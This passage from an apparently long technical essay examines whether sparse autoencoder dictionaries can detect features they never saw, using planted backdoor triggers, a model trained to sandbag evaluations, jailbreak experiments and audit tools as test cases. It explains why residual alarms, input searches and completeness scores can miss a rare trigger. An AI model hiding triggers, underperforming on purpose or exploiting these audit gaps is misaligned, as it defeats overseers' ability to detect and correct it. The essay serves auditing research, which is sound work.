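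The physics text came from the same collection as the original dictionary's training data, so the specialised training changed only how often each subject appeared. If physics makes up 1% of a collection and a feature occurs only in physics text, training on physics alone makes the feature 100 times more frequent, so a latent for it lowers the expected loss 100 times as much. Under the frequency law from Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary would need about a hundredth as many alive latents to include that feature.

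Muhamed and colleagues also tried changing the average itself. For $N$ tokens with losses $L_i$, their tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t} \log\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i} \right).$$

As $t$ approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss. If 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 10, the ordinary average is 1.009, but the tilted loss with $t = 1$ is about 3.2. One badly reconstructed token therefore has much more influence on training. But the sum includes only sampled tokens, so a feature that never fires on them has no influence at any $t$.

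Later evidence on the choice of training text is mixed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which dictionaries trained on general text often failed to find concepts that generalise across domains, and other results in which dictionaries for a single domain, such as medicine, were more stable. Training on a single domain helps only if the developer knows which one to choose. A developer would already have to suspect the phrase "violet ledger at low tide" to find text related to it.

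### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test whether a dictionary reveals a hidden behaviour by training that behaviour into a model. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used the Gaperon models, which have a harmless planted behaviour. The models continue in French or German when a fixed sequence of words follows an English prompt.

The researchers trained some dictionaries on 4 billion tokens of text, about 0.02% of which contained a trigger, and others on text with a share of about 1%. They then looked for latents that fired at the end of the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They tested the most promising latents further by adding a latent's direction on prompts without a trigger and, separately, removing a group of latents on prompts with one.

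The table shows results for JumpReLU autoencoders at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. F1 measures how well a latent detects the trigger, with 1 being perfect. The best figures in a row can come from different training runs.

| Planted behaviour | Share of data with triggers | Best F1 | Median F1 | Prompts switched by adding a latent | Fall in switching after removing latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
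| French | 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 95% | 38 points |
| French | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 7% | 2 points |

Detection was much more reliable when the training text contained more triggers. Even the lower share, one part in 5,000, is high, yet the median F1 for French was only 0.32. A trigger that occurred once in a billion tokens would presumably be far harder to find. Detection was also not enough to control the behaviour. A latent could detect the German trigger almost perfectly, but adding latents rarely made the model switch to German.

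Antoun and colleagues also trained dictionaries on text without triggers, which is the most direct test of unseen features. A latent that fires on the trigger would not by itself show that such a dictionary covers unseen features, because it might be responding to the individual words, to unusual phrases in general, or to the switch of language, all of which ordinary text can contain. Researchers would have to check that the latent fires on the complete trigger and not on similar phrases, and that changing it affects the triggered behaviour.

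Other tests apply an existing dictionary to a model that researchers have modified. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a set of versions of Llama 3.3 70B modified to have hidden behaviours. Its autoencoder tool runs the modified model on 50 fixed prompts and gives an AI auditor descriptions of the most active latents. To shorten the list, another model discards latents that represent low-level patterns and also discards tokens whose active latents do not form a coherent group. This filtering makes the output easier to read but could remove evidence of an unseen feature, which might appear as a group of unrelated latents that together approximate its direction.

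*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses public dictionaries for a small Gemma model and has a language model judge whether the descriptions of active latents relate to a planted quirk. The main measure uses prompts unrelated to the quirk. On prompts designed to trigger the quirk, the paper counts only latents related to the model's reaction, which is sensible because latents for the words in the trigger would fire even in an unmodified model.

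In all these tests, the later training might create a new feature, which a dictionary trained on the original model cannot have learned, whatever text its developers used. If the dictionary fails to capture the behaviour, the cause might therefore be the change in the model and not gaps in the training text. A planted behaviour may also be easier or harder to detect than one that arises naturally. *The Model Organism Lottery* argues in its subtitle that the interpretability of models with planted behaviours "strongly depends on training methodology".

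### Behaviours built from familiar features

A dormant behaviour need not use any unseen features. A model that switches to French after a trigger already has features for French, which ordinary French text activates. Antoun and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which found that the triggers reuse the models' existing language components instead of creating a separate mechanism.

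*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examined a model trained to underperform on evaluations. One latent, described as the assistant acknowledging that its information may be incorrect, was significantly more active on evaluations than in ordinary chat. This difference was larger than in the original model or in a version that performed normally. The researchers considered such latents weak evidence and disagreed about how useful autoencoders would have been to auditors who did not know about the behaviour.

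The jailbreak experiments also suggest that familiar latents carry relevant information. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that its latents on successful jailbreaks became more like their average on failed ones. On 1,988 new jailbreak prompts, the share that succeeded fell from 46% to 7%, and general exam accuracy stayed almost the same.

But the evidence for reuse is stronger for a behaviour's response than for its trigger. A more detailed study that Antoun and colleagues cite traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Early layers combine the trigger words into a signal. The signal then passes through directions that ordinary tests for language do not detect, and the last layer turns it into French output. A dictionary could therefore have good latents for French and still lack one for the signal that causes the switch to French.

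Reuse of latents helps most when someone monitors the model in use. If the phrase "violet ledger at low tide" made a model answer in French, a latent for French could reveal the switch the first time it happened. An auditor with only ordinary text would see that latent fire on French passages and have no reason to suspect the phrase.

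## Proposed measures of completeness and what each could bound

If an event never occurs in a sample, that limits how common it can be. As in the calculation for dead latents, an event that occurs on a share $p$ of tokens has a chance of about $e^{-pn}$ of being absent from $n$ independent tokens. This falls to 5% when

$$pn = \ln 20 \approx 3 .$$

If an event never occurs in $n$ trials, its rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For a phrase that is absent from a billion tokens, the upper bound on its rate is about 3 in a billion.

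Tokens from the same passage are not independent, so counting passages is safer. If the billion tokens came from a million passages of 1,000 tokens each, the bound would be 3 in a million passages. The bound also applies only to text drawn in the same way as the sample, so it does not cover someone who knows the phrase "violet ledger at low tide" and types it deliberately. Even without deliberate use, a service that processes a trillion tokens a day could receive the phrase 3,000 times a day at a rate of 3 in a billion.

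Researchers can search a text for a phrase, but they can check that a feature never fired only if they know its direction. Bounding all the unknown features together requires a different estimate.

### Counting what appears only once

Geneticists face a similar problem when they want to know how many new variants the next person's DNA will reveal. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, study data in which each observation can have several attributes. If $K_1$ attributes appear exactly once in $n$ observations, they estimate that the next observation will reveal

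$$\hat{M}_n = \frac{K_1}{n}$$

attributes that nobody has seen before.

We can see why by removing one observation from the sample. The list loses the attributes that only this observation had, which is $K_1/n$ attributes on average over all $n$ observations. A typical observation therefore adds about $K_1/n$ attributes that the others lack, and the next one should add about as many.

Suppose a researcher could list every feature that fires on each of a billion tokens, and 20,000 features fired exactly once. The estimate would be

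$$\frac{20{,}000}{10^9} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

new features per token, or one every 50,000 tokens. The method assumes that tokens are independent and that the next one comes from the same distribution. If features also fire independently of each other, the count of 20,000 would typically vary by only about 140 from sample to sample. Ayed and colleagues prove that no other estimator can improve on the worst-case error by more than a constant factor as the sample grows.

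This estimates how often new features will appear, not how many remain unseen. The same rate could come from 20,000 unseen features that each fire once in a billion tokens or from 20 million that each fire once in a trillion.

Ayed and colleagues tested their method on synthetic and genetic data, but it is much harder to apply to a dictionary. Sequencing can detect a genetic variant the first time it appears, whereas an autoencoder needs many examples of a feature to learn a latent for it. In Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, the average latent fired on about a million training tokens. Features that fired only once would have no latents, so counting latents would give $K_1 = 0$, which would wrongly imply that nothing new was left to find.

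Researchers could instead count how many latents of a finished dictionary fire exactly once on new text. If 1,000 latents did so in 10 million tokens, about one more latent that had counted as dead would fire for every 10,000 tokens of further text. This would improve the dead-latent test but give no information about features that have no latent.

### Overlap between training runs

Ecologists often estimate an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second group. If the first group has $n_1$ animals, the second has $n_2$, and $m$ animals are in both, the estimate is

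$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} .$$

The method assumes that the second catch contains the same share of marked animals as the whole population. For dictionaries, each training run would be a catch and each latent an animal. If two runs have $h$ latents each and share a fraction $s$ of them, the estimated total is $h/s$ latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this overlap by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights and pairing their latents one-to-one. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner by encoder direction and by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Taken at face value, this implies a total of about 440,000 features, which is $1/0.3$, or about 3.3,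 times as many as one run contains.

But this estimate assumes that every feature is equally easy to find. Suppose a model has 30,000 common features that every run finds and 10 million rare ones, of which each run finds a random 70,000. Two runs would share about 30.5% of their 100,000 latents, and the estimate would be 328,000 features, about a thirtieth of the true number.

It also assumes that every latent represents a feature. Suppose the model has only 30,000 features, every run finds all of them, and each run fills its other 70,000 latents with arbitrary directions. The overlap is then 30% and the estimate is 333,000, about 11 times too high. An overlap of about 30% could therefore come from a model with 30,000 features or one with 10 million.

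Paulo and Belrose's other results show that the simple model fails in practice. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42%. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each run, a latent from one run would be absent from eight others with probability

$$(1 - 0.42)^8 \approx 1.3\% .$$

When Paulo and Belrose trained nine runs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. The simple model also predicts that larger dictionaries should overlap more, because each would contain a larger share of the features, but Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less.

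The unmatched latents probably include both rare features and arbitrary directions. Many had good explanations, including one that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so a single run probably misses some real features. Delisle and Tan traced some run-specific latents to the dominant direction in the activations, but these were only about 1% of alive latents. They also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which individual latents often failed to recur but the subspaces they spanned largely did. This suggests that some unmatched latents are different ways of dividing up the same information.

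Comparing runs can give a lower bound on how much a dictionary lacks, if researchers check that the other run's unmatched latents add information. It can't give an upper bound, because an unseen feature would be missing from every run trained on the same text.

### Consistency as a measure of quality

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should routinely report how well dictionaries from different runs agree. Its measure pairs the decoder directions of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize their average absolute cosine similarity. A score of 1 means the dictionaries have the same directions, up to sign.

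TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160M scored 0.80 after the researchers chose the training settings that scored highest on this measure. Paulo and Belrose counted the share of pairs above a threshold instead of averaging the similarities, so the two results do not contradict each other. The average similarity was 0.96 for the latents that fired most often but only 0.51 for those that fired between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens.

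Song and colleagues also trained dictionaries on synthetic data, where they could compare agreement between runs with recovery of the true features. The table shows two cases in which the dictionary was the wrong size.

| Latents | True features | Agreement between runs | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In the larger dictionary, several latents could represent the same feature equally well, so runs disagreed even though they recovered the features accurately. In the smaller dictionary, as in Chanin's test, features without a matching latent do not affect the score. If every run found the same 80 features perfectly, both scores would be 1 even though 90% of the features were missing.

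Low agreement suggests that training has not settled on one set of directions. Even high agreement shows only that a result is repeatable, and does not bound what the dictionary is missing.

### Certifying that a feature is recovered

Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, try to prove when a feature found by one dictionary must also be present in another. Suppose the first dictionary has a direction $d$ with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to a true feature $f$, and the threshold for recovery is 0.93. If the second dictionary has a direction $d'$ close to $d$, and all three vectors have length one, then

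$$f^{\top} d' \;\ge\; f^{\top} d - \lVert d - d' \rVert .$$

The feature must therefore count as recovered in the second dictionary if $d$ and $d'$ are at most 0.04 apart, an angle of about 2.3 degrees. Tajfar and Tajfar call this type of condition a certificate. They also prove conditions under which a feature must remain unrecovered.

The certificates were tested on synthetic data with 384 known features in 100 dimensions, using three training runs with 1,024 latents each. They were never wrong, but they did not usefully certify any feature between independently trained dictionaries, or even between two checkpoints of the same run. The directions near a feature typically moved by about 21 or 22 degrees between checkpoints, while a typical feature was only 3 to 5 degrees from the threshold.

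At a threshold of about 0.93, 55% of the features counted as recovered in at least one run but not in all three. At a threshold of 0.8, every run recovered at least 97% of the features. Much of the instability therefore arises because many features are close to the stricter threshold. The average similarity to the true features hardly changed between runs.

Tajfar and Tajfar state that AI agents drafted the proofs, the experiment code and the text. A separate AI reviewer checked the proofs, but some points are still unresolved. No human mathematician other than the two researchers has verified the proofs. The inequality above is easy to check by hand, but the more complicated results need independent review.

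Even a certificate that worked between training runs would be hard to use on a language model, because it requires knowing the true features. It would only show that a second dictionary had recovered the same feature as the first, not that the first had recovered every feature.

### Completeness scores for circuit graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) already reports a "completeness score", but it measures the explanation of a single prompt. The paper explains predictions using cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a layer's MLP (its block of neurons) from the MLP's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones.

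Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions. The resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure.

To study one prompt more closely, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's error back at each layer and token, and hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. They then draw a graph of how input tokens, latents and errors influence the output. With the errors included, the output matches the original model's exactly, but they caution that this doesn't guarantee the two use the same mechanisms. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that the match holds only for that input, because the errors are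 specific to it.

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on these errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that begins at the input tokens rather than at errors. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from tokens or latents, averaged so that influential nodes count more.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error, and the latent gets 70% of its input from tokens and 30% from another error. The replacement score is

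$$0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56 .$$

The completeness score is 0.76, the weighted average of 0.8 for the output (weight 1) and 0.7 for the latent (weight 0.8).

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a completeness score of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62 on Qwen3-8B-Base. About 38% of the traced influence therefore began at errors, although errors supplied only about 10% of the input to a typical influential node. The first share is larger because small errors at each layer add up along a path.

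For a given prompt, the replacement score bounds how much the unexplained errors contribute to the output through the paths in the graph. Because the attention patterns are fixed, this bound does not cover missing features that act by changing where the model attends. It also does not cover what the dictionary lacks for other prompts.

A graph can get a perfect score without having the right features, even for the prompt it describes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that graphs built from MLP neurons reach a replacement score of 1.0 when they include every neuron. These graphs have no remaining error, but many of their neurons may be polysemantic.

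### Reading the weights

The earlier construction gave two models with identical scores but different weights. In the altered model, a unit just after the autoencoder's layer reads the activation along the direction $v$, which is part of the unit's weights even if nobody ever types the trigger phrase.

A list of every neuron's input weights would therefore contain $v$, and compiling it would require no sampled text. However, the unit in the construction reads only one feature, and a real neuron may read a mixture of many. The list would completely describe what the neurons read, but it would not separate the features.

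A layer's weights can give an upper bound on the number of dimensions it uses. Suppose the neurons in an MLP read only 2,000 of the 2,304 dimensions in the residual stream. A feature that lay entirely in the other 304 could not directly affect that MLP on any input. But because of superposition, the 2,000 dimensions could still contain any number of features.

Ameisen and colleagues also examined the weights that connect latents across all prompts. Interference often made these weights harder to interpret than the graph for one prompt. Two unrelated latents can have slightly overlapping directions, which creates a weight between them even if they never fire together. Data on which latents fire together can help identify the connections that matter, but the analysis then depends on a sample again. The latents also depend on a sample, since they were trained on sampled activations.

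Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to the weights themselves. It splits a weight matrix into a sum of simpler parts,

$$W = \sum_c P_c ,$$

so that the model needs only a few parts on any one input. The sum covers all the weights, including those of a dormant mechanism. But current methods still use sampled inputs to decide how to divide the weights into parts. If no sampled input uses the trigger mechanism, its weights could end up in any part, or spread over several, without affecting how well the parts work on the sample.

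This still improves on a dictionary, because the mechanism must be somewhere in the sum. Researchers could look for weights that no sampled input needs, but an ordinary model might also have many harmless unused weights.

### Searching for inputs with large residuals

Researchers can search for rare inputs that a dictionary reconstructs poorly instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample. They can start with an ordinary prompt and repeatedly change its words to make the residual larger. Any input they find this way is evidence of a reconstruction failure, but they would still have to check whether a missing feature caused it.

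A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. In the altered model, the trigger unit outputs zero unless all five words match, so a prompt with four correct words produces the same activation as in the original model and gives no sign that the search is close. Trying all $10^{20}$ five-word phrases from a 10,000-word vocabulary, at a million per second, would take about 3 million years.

Searching the activation space directly would be easier, but many vectors with large residuals may be impossible for any prompt to produce. For example, there may be no prompt that produces the vector $c\,v$ on its own.

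A search for inputs on which a dictionary fails can give a lower bound on how badly it fails. The search gives an upper bound only if it covers every possible input or comes with a proof that the dictionary does no worse on any other input.

### Using the residual as an alarm

A developer could also measure the residual while people use the model and raise an alarm when it is unusually large. This would test the inputs people actually send, including any trigger absent from the training text.

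Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the largest residual in $n$ test passages. If a new passage comes from the same distribution, the chance of a false alarm is at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1} .$$

With 999,999 test passages, that is at most one false alarm per million passages on average. This limits false alarms on ordinary text but not the number of unseen features the alarm misses.

The alarm could well miss a feature. In the earlier example, 50 features of equal strength are active on each token, so each carries 2% of the variance. If the dictionary normally leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, one unseen feature would raise this to about 22% on its token, and ordinary residuals could easily vary by more than that. The alarm would be more likely to detect an unusually strong feature.

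Unrelated latents can also reconstruct part of an unseen feature and shrink its residual. If the dictionary were an orthonormal basis, the residual would always be zero, and a residual check would never flag an unseen feature.

An alarm on its own therefore gives no upper bound. I think it is still one of the more useful proposals, because it can respond to a trigger the first time someone uses it. A developer could then hold the model's answer for review, even without knowing which feature caused the alarm. But an auditor can't rely on it to check for a hidden trigger before release, because the alarm responds only when someone uses the trigger.

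### What an upper bound would need

An upper bound on unseen features must cover every activation that the model can reach, and not only those in a sample. Let $R$ be the set of activations that some permitted input can produce. A first requirement might be that the reconstruction error is small everywhere in this set:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in R .$$

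This would rule out a large residual on any input, including a trigger phrase. But the orthonormal basis meets the requirement with $\varepsilon = 0$, so meeting the requirement is not enough. The proof would also have to limit the number of active latents on every reachable activation and show that the model's features satisfy conditions like those in the uniqueness theorem.

For very short inputs, researchers could check every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion prompts of two tokens, fewer than the number of activations in some dictionaries' training data. But it allows 125 trillion prompts of three tokens and about $10^{4699}$ of 1,000 tokens.

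Formal verification tries to prove a statement about all these inputs without running each one. One such method, interval analysis, calculates a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the network. For example, if a unit has five inputs, each between 0 and 1, their sum minus 4 can't exceed 1. This upper limit would correctly show that the trigger unit might fire.

Interval analysis takes little compute, but its limits can be wider than necessary. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero. One input is 1 if the first word is "violet", and the other is 1 if the first word is "ledger"; otherwise they are 0. The inputs can't both be 1, so the unit always outputs 0. Interval analysis bounds each input separately, which gives an upper limit of 1 for the output. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the limits are too wide to be useful.

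An exact method would track these relationships, but the computation required can grow exponentially. If 300 ReLU units could each be either on or off, there would be up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Good algorithms can exclude many of these without checking them one by one, but the general problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Attention makes the problem even harder for language models because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

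Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can alter certain models in ways that no efficient test can detect.

A narrower guarantee may be more realistic. If a system accepts only a form with three fields and 1,000 allowed values in each, it has a billion possible inputs. A developer could run all of them and check whether the model did anything harmful on each, without needing a complete dictionary. The developer would have to repeat the check if the system began to accept free text.
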